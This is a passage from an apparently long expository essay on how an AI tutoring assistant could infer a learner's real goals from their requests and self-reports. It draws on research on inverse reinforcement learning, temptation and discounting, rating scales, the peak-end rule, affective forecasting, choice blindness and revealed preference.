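Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for false beliefs and temptation. They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. A person who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but change their mind when the 30th day comes and take the $100.

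Suppose a full solution brings relief worth 3 immediately, and working from a hint brings skill worth 5 an hour later. With k = 1 per hour, a person choosing at nine in the evening values the solution at 3 and the hint at 5/2 = 2.5, so they ask for the solution. Ten hours earlier, they would have valued the solution at 3/11 = 0.27 and the hint at 5/12 = 0.42, and would have planned to use the hint. An assistant that sees only the evening requests would probably conclude that the person has goal F.

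Evans and colleagues distinguish naive people, who don't expect to change their minds, from sophisticated people, who do. In their example, both want to eat at a vegetarian café. The naive person takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in. The sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid the shop. A learner who asks an assistant in the morning not to give them solutions that evening is acting like the sophisticated person, and their request is good evidence of goal L.

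The model calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and randomness, given the person's route. In one test, a person chose doughnuts two times out of three, but the model still gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. A model that left out temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts and could account for the café visit only as random. When the person took the long route and a noodle shop on that side of town was closed, the model produced another explanation, that they wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

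The 120 participants in an experiment also favoured temptation as the explanation for the naive person's route, and avoiding temptation for the sophisticated person's. They had already seen the person go to the vegetarian café twice, which made these the natural explanations. The model's inferences about other people's choices therefore roughly match ours, though this doesn't show that either are right. Evans and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a person's preference, and they chose the value the person would put on each option without discounting. This definition favours the morning plan over the evening request.

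### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Behaviour alone cannot show that the morning plan is the one to count, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so even perfect knowledge of what someone does rules out no reward function.

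Under softmax choice, someone who values the solution at 2 and the hint at 0, with β = 1, asks for the solution 88% of the time. Someone who values the solution at −2 and the hint at 0, with β = −1, asks for it just as often, because a negative β means they tend to choose whatever is worse for them. Reversing both signs leaves β·V unchanged, so the two people behave identically in every situation.

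Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not help identify their goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. A program that contains both needs only a short addition to produce the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. But some absurd explanations are hardly more complex than that description, such as that the person wants nothing and simply acts as they do, or that they want to perform exactly the actions they perform. A sensible explanation is longer because it also has to say which actions were mistakes. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the program, so we cannot use simplicity to tell whether someone wants a thing or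 wants to avoid it.

The argument is partly informal, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation is short. But that would amount to building the answer into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's rewards or planning that cannot come from observation alone.

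Even if people plan perfectly, their behaviour may not be enough to determine their goals. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the number of unknowns in models that assume perfect planning with the number of facts that behaviour provides. With two states (rested and tired) and two actions (asking for a hint or the solution), their formula gives 11 unknowns, covering rewards, beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much the future counts. Behaviour provides only two facts, which are how often the person asks for the solution when rested and how often when tired. An assistant that cannot see tiredness cannot measure these two rates separately.

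Chang, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove that behaviour does not in general identify all the parts of a POMDP. They also prove that it identifies the remaining rewards and the hidden dynamics if the observer already knows five things:

- how many hidden states there are
- what the decision-maker believed at the start
- how much they discount the future
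- how the random part of their choices is distributed
- what one reference action is worth to them in every state

These conditions can be reasonable for machines. Chang and colleagues applied their method to records of bus engine replacements by managers who had to judge each engine's state from indirect signs. Allowing for the managers' uncertainty improved the fit, measured by log-likelihood, by 17.7%.

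For a tired learner, the last condition is hard to meet. The obvious reference action is to stop working, but stopping is worth more to a tired person than to a rested one. If the assistant assumes stopping is always worth 0, its model can still fit the person's behaviour perfectly, but the person's relief will look like a dislike of both hints and solutions. Chang and colleagues also assume that the observer sees every signal the decision-maker sees, but a person has many signs of their own tiredness that the assistant never sees.

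Knowing a person's goal can help us infer their beliefs from what they do. Rawat and Rust mention a study that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves, which was possible because the researchers could safely assume the players wanted to win. Similarly, an assistant that knew someone wanted to learn could infer from their requests how useful they think solutions are.

### How wrong can the model be?

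Every model of how people choose is wrong to some extent, and a slightly wrong model could lead to a slightly wrong inferred reward or a very wrong one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from three standard models, including softmax choice, before the inferred reward becomes unreliable.

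Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues found that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic. An assistant could easily make this mistake if its hint button is hidden in a menu. A learner who has never noticed the button will keep asking for solutions, and the assistant will treat each request as a decision to reject the hint.

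### Are modest assumptions enough?

A practical person might reply that nobody seriously thinks users want the opposite of what they ask for. If we assume that people mostly choose what serves their goals, and watch them in enough different situations, we should be able to rule out the strange explanations. People understand one another in much this way. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves note that people often agree about who is being irrational, and so must share some normative assumptions.

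We can test this reply on five people who all ask for the full solution 65% of the time. Two are the tired learner and the mistaken learner from the example about beliefs. The other three are someone with goal F, someone with no goals who acts purely from habit, and a rested, well-informed learner with β = −1.

| Explanation | Now | After a night's rest | After hearing how little solutions teach |
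|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the exercise finished | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Wants to learn, but is tired | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| Wants to learn, but overrates solutions | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| Has no goal and acts from habit | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Wants to learn, but tends to choose the worse option | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The two new situations identify the tired learner and the mistaken one, which no assumption about goals could have done. Identifying the other three requires the assumption, because more situations would not help in general. Any pattern of behaviour could come from the habits of a person with no goals. The mathematical results about varied environments do not contradict this, since Amin and Singh assume that people choose optimally, and Cao and colleagues assume a softmax rule with a known, positive amount of randomness. Both also assume that the reward stays the same across situations.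 A night's rest is a good test of tiredness only if the person still wants the same thing in the morning, which they may not if the deadline has passed.

So the reply works well against the strange explanations. The last row is more troublesome because it includes some ordinary people. A learner who plans every morning to work things out and asks for the solution every evening also keeps choosing what they consider the worse option. An assistant that assumes people mostly choose what serves them will decide that this learner has goal F, while one that uses Evans and colleagues' assumption may decide on goal L. Both assumptions seem modest, but they give opposite answers about the people for whom the question matters most.

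There is good evidence that the reply holds for many outcome goals. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. They also point out that some predictions are the same under every reward that fits the data, so an observer may not need to identify the true one. But rewards that fit equally well can give different predictions once the consequences of actions change, and an assistant changes those consequences whenever it helps. Drivers also find out sooner than learners whether they got the right kind of help.

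### Limited foresight

Some apparent irrationality may come from not looking far ahead. A person who thinks only about tonight may ask for the full solution even though they care about next week's exam. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds limited foresight into the planner. The method learns one reward function and several ways of acting on it. Each way adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a rough estimate for everything later. Another network sets how much weight each one gets in the current situation.

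They applied it to records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. On episodes not used to fit it, the method predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. A version that kept foresight constant within each episode reached 61.7% and 67.5%, so letting foresight vary with the situation improved the predictions somewhat.

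For pedestrians, the inferred reward was higher for walking forward than for standing still in all ten kinds of situation that the researchers compared, although people stood still more often in six of them. One would hope for such differences from a method that separates what people want from how they try to get it. But a program that copied people's actions, without using a reward, predicted them even better than the new method did, at 68.9% and 79.4%, so good predictions are weak evidence that a method has found the right goal. The new method's rewards were also fairly similar to the standard method's, with average correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, so most of the improvement probably came from a better account of planning.

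It is unclear whether the inferred foresight is a real trait of the person. Pedestrians whose foresight varied more tended to report less anxiety, but the correlation was only −0.30 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how well people did the task. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the measure by putting people under time pressure, which should shorten their foresight without changing their goals.

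### Goals that change along the way

A learner who has failed three times may stop wanting to learn and just want the exercise to be over. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, present a method for inferring such changes, called PRISM. A small neural network reads everything that has happened so far and gives a probability f_k to each possible goal k. The method then combines this with how well each goal explains the latest action:

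P(goal k) = f_k · P(a | s, k) / Σ_j f_j · P(a | s, j)

This is the same Bayesian update as in the exercise example, except that the starting probabilities depend on the person's history. If three failed attempts had raised the probability of F to 80%, a request for the solution would leave the probability of L at 9% instead of 27%.

Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated traveller with a hidden frustration counter. The counter rose by one at each barrier, and the traveller's chance of giving up was 15% times the counter, up to 90%. A learner who followed this rule would have a 67% chance of giving up within three failed attempts. PRISM's probabilities tracked the hidden counter, and it predicted the traveller's actions better than four other methods, though one that ignored all but the most recent goal came close.

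The researchers then used PRISM on recordings of ten thirsty mice in a dark maze. With three goals, it found one pattern of movement towards the water, one towards home and one that looked like exploring. The data did not determine the number of goals, because predictions kept improving up to six, the most they tried, though by less each time. They chose three partly because the maze had two obvious destinations. An assistant that could assign a person many goals would have a similar problem, since it could explain every change in their behaviour by a new goal and never consider that they were tired.

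PRISM also needs a complete record of behaviour before it starts, so it could not yet follow a person's goals during a conversation. Even a complete record of an evening may not show whether the person gave up or just got tired. The assistant could offer a similar exercise the next day and see whether the person tries it, or ask them that evening whether they still want to learn the skill.

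## Asking people what they feel and want

An assistant can treat an answer as evidence about the goal in the same way as a request. In the exercise example, the person asked for the full solution, which left the probability of L at 27%. Suppose the assistant now asks what they want from the exercise, and they reply, "I want to learn this." If 90% of people with goal L say so, but 40% of people with goal F do too because it sounds good, the probability of L rises only to 46%:

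P(L) = 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.46

Any other answer would have lowered the probability to 6%. Such an answer is strong evidence because people who want to learn have little reason to hide it. Saying that they want to learn is weak evidence, since some people say it because it sounds good. Asking again would not help much, because those people will probably say it again.

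### What a rating measures

People often report feelings as numbers, such as 60 out of 100 for tiredness. Two people who both answer 60 may not be equally tired, since one of them may give high numbers to everything. A simple model of this is:

report = offset + scale × state + error

The offset is the amount a person adds to every rating. The scale is how much their ratings differ for a given difference in their states. The error changes from one answer to the next.

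The assistant can estimate the offset and scale of a person's ratings with anchoring questions, which should have the same correct answer for everybody. Suppose it describes two evenings of work, which people rate for tiredness at 30 and 80 on average. One person rates them at 40 and 65, so their scale is (65 − 40)/(80 − 30) = 0.5 and their offset is 40 − 0.5 × 30 = 25. If they then rate their own tiredness at 60, that corresponds to (60 − 25)/0.5 = 70 for an average person.

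This works only if people rate themselves the same way they rate the descriptions and everyone imagines the same evening. *Response Style Characterization for Repeated Measures Using the Visual Analogue Scale* (2024) lists both as requirements of the method. People often imagine different evenings, because they fill in missing details from their own lives.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, partly avoided this problem by using pictures as well as descriptions. Their 3,358 participants answered 18 anchoring questions, such as how dark a grey circle was, on a slider from 0 to 100. The offsets, measured near 60 on the slider, had a standard deviation of about 8 points, and 95% of the scales were between 0.4 and 1.6. The largest source of error in a single answer had a standard deviation of about 16 points.

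With errors that large, two anchoring questions are far too few to correct one person's ratings. The estimated scale of 0.5 in the example would have a standard error of about 0.45. Even with all 18 questions, the average standard error was 0.27, while the standard deviation of true scales across people was only about 0.3. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages and correlations for whole groups, not individual answers. An assistant could instead add the offset and scale to its list of hidden states, starting from how they vary in the population, so that it remains appropriately uncertain about what a person means by 60.

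Repeating a question helps show how a person's state changes. If someone rates their tiredness at 45 at seven o'clock and 60 at nine, their offset cancels out, so the rise must come from their state or from error. If each rating had an error of 16 points, the difference would have an error of 23, which is more than the 15-point rise. The real error is probably smaller, because Benjamin and colleagues' figure includes people's particular ways of using the scale for each question, and these would also cancel. Anchoring questions are still needed to distinguish a person who is always tired from one who always gives high numbers, because repeating the question can never do so.

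The model also assumes that each step on the scale is the same size. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, tested this by asking 1,127 people in the US and UK to place the 11 possible answers to a life satisfaction question along a line. They scored the results from 0, for equal gaps, to 1, for a single gap that takes up the whole line. After they excluded people who failed checks and corrected for low effort, the average score was 0.17, compared with about 0.3 for random placement. They call this mildly non-linear, but it means the standard deviation of the gaps is about half the average gap.

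They then reanalysed more than 80 published papers. Plausibly uneven steps between ratings could reverse the direction of about a quarter of the results on wellbeing, and barely significant results could easily lose their statistical significance. Precisely estimated results were much more robust. Even where the direction of two effects was fairly secure, as with unemployment and income, the size of one relative to the other could change a lot. So ratings are better at showing a clear effect, such as that breaks make a person less tired, than at showing how much tiredness a new skill is worth to them. The assistant needs the second quantity for c in the learner's reward, which weighs exhaustion against learning.

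Some people use only a few of the available numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does this. A small change in such a person's tiredness may not affect their rating.

### Now, before, later and overall

People can rate the same feeling quite differently depending on whether they report it as it happens, remember it or predict it. Experience sampling means asking people about their feelings at moments during their ordinary lives.

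| Question | What it can measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How tired are you right now? | The present feeling, before memory alters it | What happens between questions; whether the person minds |
| How was this evening's session? | The experience as remembered, which may affect whether they come back | How long the unpleasant parts lasted |
| How will you feel tomorrow if you take the solution? | What the person expects, which may explain their choice | How quickly they will get used to the result |
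| What do you want from these exercises overall? | The goal they endorse | What they will want when they are tired |

Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, asked 209 people about much the same feelings in several of these ways. For a week, participants rated positive feelings, such as relaxed and excited, and negative ones, such as anxious and sad, nine times a day on their phones. Each evening, they also rated the day as a whole and predicted the next one. The averages, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

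| Period rated | Positive feelings | Negative feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Right now | 43 | 24 |
| Today, in the evening | 45 | 29 |
| The past 7 days | 49 | 32 |
| Tomorrow (prediction) | 47 | 30 |
| The next week (prediction) | 47 | 40 |

People found the week less unpleasant in the moment than they had predicted or later remembered. Missing data may explain some of the difference, because people answered only 71% of the daytime surveys and may have skipped them when they were busy or upset.

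People were also poor at predicting how one day would differ from another. When they predicted that the next day would be 10 points more positive than usual for them, it was only about 2.6 points more positive. They were much better at predicting how positive their days generally were. A person whose predictions were on average 10 points more positive than other people's had days that were about 8 points more positive. An assistant that asks "how will you feel tomorrow?" may therefore learn more about how the person usually feels than about how they will feel tomorrow.

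### Memory and the last few minutes

In 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman published a study of 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having kidney stones broken up. The patients rated their pain throughout the procedure and later judged their total pain. These judgements closely matched how much pain they had felt at the worst moment and in the last three minutes, and patients did not remember long procedures as much worse than short ones. Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule.

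Suppose someone's frustration with an exercise is 3 in the first hour, 5 in the second and 8 in the third. If they stop there, the average of their peak and final frustration is 8. If they spend a fourth hour on easier work, with a frustration of 4, that average falls to 6, so they may remember the longer session as better even though their total frustration has risen from 16 to 20.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial with 682 patients that tested how the end of the procedure affects their memory of it. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument still for up to three minutes before removing it, which made the end less painful. These patients rated their pain in the last minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for the others, and later rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9. Their procedures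 were only about a minute longer on average, so the trial is better evidence that a mild ending improves memories than that people prefer more pain to less.

The later ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain, which was higher than with the peak (0.44) or the final minutes (0.33), but only 0.10 with duration. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, a meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), also found a large peak-end effect and a weaker effect of duration. So if an assistant asks how a session was, the answer should give it a fair idea of how intense the frustration was but very little idea of how long it lasted, which the assistant would have to get from the clock.

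### Predicting a feeling

People also make errors when they predict their own feelings. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports six studies in which people overestimated how long they would feel bad after events such as a break-up or an election defeat. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) reviews later work, including a study of students about to be randomly assigned to dormitories. The students expected a desirable or undesirable dormitory to make a large difference to their happiness, but a year later, those in desirable and undesirable dormitories were almost equally happy.

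Wilson and Gilbert give two main reasons for mistakes in predicting feelings. People forget how many other things will occupy them, and they fail to foresee how quickly they will explain a disappointment to themselves and recover. The first mistake can be partly corrected. Football fans made more moderate predictions about how they would feel after a game when researchers first had them think about what else they would be doing. An assistant could similarly ask a learner who dreads failing an exercise what else they have planned for the next day.

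More recent work suggests that people don't always exaggerate how strongly they will feel. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* points to studies in which people underestimated their feelings or predicted them accurately. According to *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people predict how strongly they will feel about an event better than how they will feel in general. This is a good reason to ask "how pleased would you be to have solved this yourself?" rather than "how happy will you be tomorrow?"

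People can also underestimate a feeling because they are not in the relevant state when they predict it. In Wilson and Gilbert's example, shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. A rested learner may likewise underestimate how much they will want the full solution that evening.

### Feeling that you have learned

An assistant might also ask people whether a session taught them anything. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested how well students can answer this in two physics courses at Harvard. They compared two kinds of class, a choice similar to the one between giving a solution and giving a hint. In one, the instructor solved the problems while students listened and filled in the answers. In the other, small groups tried each problem first, with help from the instructor,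 and then got the same solution.

All 149 students had one class of each kind, on different topics, and the researchers randomly assigned which kind each student had for which topic. After each class, the students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test. Those who had tried the problems first scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower.

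Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistook the smoothness of the lecture for learning, and their own struggle for a lack of it. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively felt that they had learned more, and in interviews they mostly took "effectively" to mean clearly and smoothly. Once the researchers accounted for students' opinions of the teaching, the kind of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. Students who already knew more physics also judged their learning more accurately. Students may have reported their feelings accurately in both classes and erred only in treating those feelings as a measure of learning.

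In the measurement model, this error depends on what kind of help the person got, so it will not average out over many ratings. If learners react to full solutions as these students did to lectures, an assistant that relied on their ratings would conclude that solutions teach more than hints and become more confident with every session.

Subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's rating after a full solution would not solve the problem, because the effect differs between groups. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found a similar pattern in ordinary courses. In courses with little group activity, 77% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot of it. But in the randomised trial in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had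 learned more in the active sessions. This may be because more advanced students are better at judging their own learning. The safest way for an assistant to find out whether someone has learned something is to have them try a new exercise without help.

### How well people know their own minds

Researchers have long debated which questions people can answer about themselves. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their behaviour much as an observer would, by working out what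 seems plausible.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they used a card trick to hand over the face the person had *not* chosen, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed at most 26% of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they usually gave reasons, some of which mentioned features that only the face they had been handed had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

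People might be more likely to notice that their answer has been switched if it matters more to them than a choice between two strangers' faces, but many still miss it. In a 2012 survey by Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 69% of participants accepted at least one of two reversed versions of their own answers to moral questions. So when an assistant reads back its record of what a person said they wanted, the person's agreement is weak evidence that the record is right.

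None of this shows that people are wrong about what they feel. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their current sensations, and know more about their own emotions and plans than an observer does. But the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people make large mistakes even about their present conscious experience, and even when they reflect carefully. He describes sincerely denying that he is angry about having to do the dishes, while his wife can see the anger in his face.

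The psychologist Russell Hurlburt agrees that untrained people are often wrong about their inner lives in general, but argues that they can learn to describe single moments well. In his method, a person carries a beeper that sounds at random times, and notes what they were experiencing just before each beep. Within a day, an interviewer goes through the notes with them, asking about the experiences but not their causes. People usually get better at describing their experiences over several days. In 2007, Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel published a book about their joint interviews with one woman who used the method. Hurlburt was willing to believe much of what she said about her experiences, while Schwitzgebel remained more doubtful, partly because her reports were so hard to check.

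Hurlburt's defence is fairly convincing for the simple reports an assistant needs. The assistant has to know roughly how tired a person is, not whether their thoughts are in words or pictures. But it usually can't interview its users for several days, so it should rely on the parts of his method that need no training, such as asking about one recent moment and not asking for reasons. "Are you tired?" is a reasonable question, but someone asked "Did you ask for the solution because you were tired?" might have to guess.

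### When and how to ask

The best time to ask depends on the question. The assistant should ask about tiredness during the session, preferably at a natural break, because people's memories of it will depend heavily on how it ended. It should ask about the goal before the work starts, when the person is rested and no solution is within reach. Their answer may still poorly predict what they will want at nine in the evening, so the assistant may have to ask about that separately.

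Frequent questions are also a burden. Moeck and colleagues paid their participants, who still missed 29% of the nine daytime surveys, compared with 11% of the evening ones. Someone who came for help with a program would probably tolerate far fewer. Tiredness can change within an hour, so it may be worth asking about it once or twice in a long session. One question about the goal may be enough for a whole course unless something changes. Ratings from the same evening are easier to compare than ratings from different months. When Benjamin and colleagues questioned people again, typically after seven weeks, only about half of the variation in their offsets had persisted.

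The wording should make both answers equally easy to give. Suppose the assistant asks, "Is this one you want to learn from, or one you want to get out of the way? Either is fine." If 80% of learners and 20% of people with goal F then say they want to learn from it, that answer raises the probability of L from 27% to 60%, compared with 46% for the original question.

The assistant should also make clear whether it is asking about now or about the person's aims in general. The first calculation assumed that tired learners answer like fresh ones, but a tired learner may take "what do you want?" to mean "what do you want tonight?" If only half of the tired learners say they want to learn, that answer raises the probability of L to just 35%, and any other answer lowers it to 21% instead of 6%. Two short questions, one about tonight and one about the course, would help the assistant distinguish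 tiredness from the goal.

Asking people about their feelings can also change their answers, or change the people themselves. Patrick Shrout and colleagues reported in 2018 that people tend to rate their negative feelings higher the first time they answer than they do later. An assistant that compared a new user's first two ratings might wrongly conclude that its help had made them feel better.

Asking people for their reasons seems especially likely to have side effects. In a 1993 experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, some students had to explain why they liked or disliked several posters before choosing one to take home. A few weeks later, they were less satisfied with their choice than students who had not given reasons. Wilson and Gilbert describe a study in which students in a library unexpectedly received a dollar coin attached to a card. Five minutes later, they were in a better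 mood if the card made it hard to explain why they had received the money. If the same is true of programming exercises, an assistant that asks people why they enjoy one may reduce their enjoyment.

An assistant can also change what people want by repeating their answers back to them. In later experiments on choice blindness, Johansson and colleagues led people to believe they had chosen a face that they had actually rejected. When people chose between the same faces again, they had become more likely to choose the one they had first rejected. If an assistant keeps telling someone that they are the sort of person who wants hints, they may come to agree, even if that wasn't true when it first asked.

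## When choices and self-reports disagree

Suppose a learner tells the assistant on Sunday that they want to work exercises out for themselves, then asks for the full solution on four of the next five evenings. The assistant can use Bayes' rule to combine the statement with the requests, but it must first decide whether to estimate what the learner will choose, what they will enjoy, or what they would approve of after thinking it over. Economists have argued for nearly a century about which of these counts as what a person really wants.

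### From pleasure to choice and back

Early economists took the idea of utility from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who meant by it pleasure and the absence of pain. Nobody could measure pleasure, so by the 1930s many economists had stopped asking how much people liked things and asked only which they preferred. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* describes this change and the next as attempts to base the theory on things people can observe. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson objected that even the newest theory contained "vestigial traces of the utility concept" and proposed to start from choices alone. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

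The central rule of revealed preference theory is that if someone chooses A when they could have had B, they should choose B only when A is not available. For example, a learner who takes a hint when the assistant also offers the solution should take the solution only when there is no hint. Someone who takes hints in the morning and solutions at night, when both are offered each time, breaks the rule. An economist could make these choices consistent with the rule by treating a solution at night as a different option from a solution in the morning, but then the choices no longer show which kind of help the person prefers overall. The rule also doesn't detect regret, so a person who always asks for the solution and always regrets it still satisfies it.

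Consistent choices show what is good for a person only if we assume that people choose what is good for them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this assumption can fail with the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of chips. The host concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl, and the guest finishes that too. The guest goes home wishing they had eaten less, so the host's attempt to help has made things worse.

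Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argue in *Back to Bentham?* that economists should measure pleasure and pain. They distinguish an outcome's decision utility, which is its weight in someone's choices, from its experienced utility, which is how good or bad it feels. In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He never remembers the shock, so his choices show no preference between the toasters, even though one hurts him.

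Kahneman and colleagues calculate the experienced utility of an episode by adding up how the person feels at each moment. They prove that this method follows from a few simple conditions, for example that adding a neutral period changes nothing and that replacing part of an episode with something better improves the whole. Every minute therefore counts equally, regardless of when it comes or whether the person remembers it.

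In one experiment, people's choices went against their experience. Each of 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by one degree. When the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one, even though it had all the pain of the shorter one and some more. Among the 21 people whose pain fell clearly in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose it. People seem to have chosen by memory, and under the peak-end rule they would remember the longer trial as less painful.

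This choice looks like a mistake by people's own standards. When Kahneman and colleagues showed people descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side, they nearly always preferred the short one. But the case is unusually simple, because neither trial offered anything except discomfort. The researchers limit their analysis to situations where someone has already judged that experience is what matters.

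### Choosing less happiness on purpose

Many choices depend on more than how a person expects to feel. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked 2,699 people about pairs of options, such as a job paying $80,000 that leaves time for 7.5 hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 that leaves time for 6. People said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier, though in some versions they answered only one question. The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average.

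The disagreements were not random. These are some of the results for students, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way:

| Choice | Would choose the first, but expect the second to make them happier | Would choose the second, but expect the first to make them happier |
|---|---|---|
| Practical career or following an interest | 35% | 3% |
| More income or more sleep | 23% | 1% |
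| Selective college or more sociable one | 22% | 3% |
| Saving money or visiting family | 12% | 5% |
| Apple or orange | 2% | 3% |

If people had just been careless, they would have made both kinds of reversal about equally often, as they did with the fruit. The other students mostly gave up happiness for money, education or a career. Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor of what people would choose. A sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status helped explain the rest.

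Mispredicting a feeling can't explain these reversals, because both answers depend on the same predictions. Someone who wrongly expects to be happier with more sleep should still choose more sleep if happiness is all they want. A wish to look ambitious might explain some of the reversals. The choices were hypothetical, but in 2014 the same four economists found similar differences in real ones. They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students weighed features such as prestige differently in their rankings than in their predictions of their own happiness.

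In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a much more extreme case, a machine that can give people any experience they like. Someone floating in a tank would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not know it wasn't real. Nozick expects most of us to refuse to plug in for life. He suggests that we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have the experience of it.

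One reply is that people refuse because they prefer the life they already have. In studies published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the situation by asking people to imagine they had been in such a machine all along. Only about half wanted to leave when he told them nothing about their real lives, and most wanted to stay when he told them they were really in prison. Attachment to the familiar therefore probably explains some of the refusals. But many people wanted to leave a pleasant machine for an unknown life, which nobody should want if experience were all that mattered to them.

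Defenders of hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter for how well someone's life goes, also argue that people may not believe the machine would work. Or people may value contact with reality only because it usually makes them happier, which would make their reaction to such a strange case misleading. These replies may save hedonism as a theory of what is good for a person, but they do less to show that someone who refuses the machine is mistaken about what they want. A parent might accept that the machine would give them a better life and still prefer to raise their actual children.

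This weaker conclusion is enough for an assistant. A learner who chooses a frustrating hint over a pleasant solution may know that they would enjoy the solution more. If an assistant gave them only the feeling of understanding recursion, it would be giving them a version of the experience machine, which they did not ask for.

### What people like and keep coming back to

People can also keep seeking something they enjoy less than they used to. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. Some of their evidence came from rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The rats made no effort to get sugar, but their faces showed the usual signs of pleasure when researchers put it in their mouths.

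In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for the opposite pattern, wanting without liking, in people who talk to AI. They made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B by adjusting its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a randomly assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation with one version and answered questions again a month later.

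At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the warm versions and risen for the cold ones. People rated the two about equally helpful throughout.

Measures of attachment moved in the opposite direction. People with the warm versions said they felt sadder when conversations ended than people with the cold versions did, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, again by about 6 points. Yet the warm versions had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

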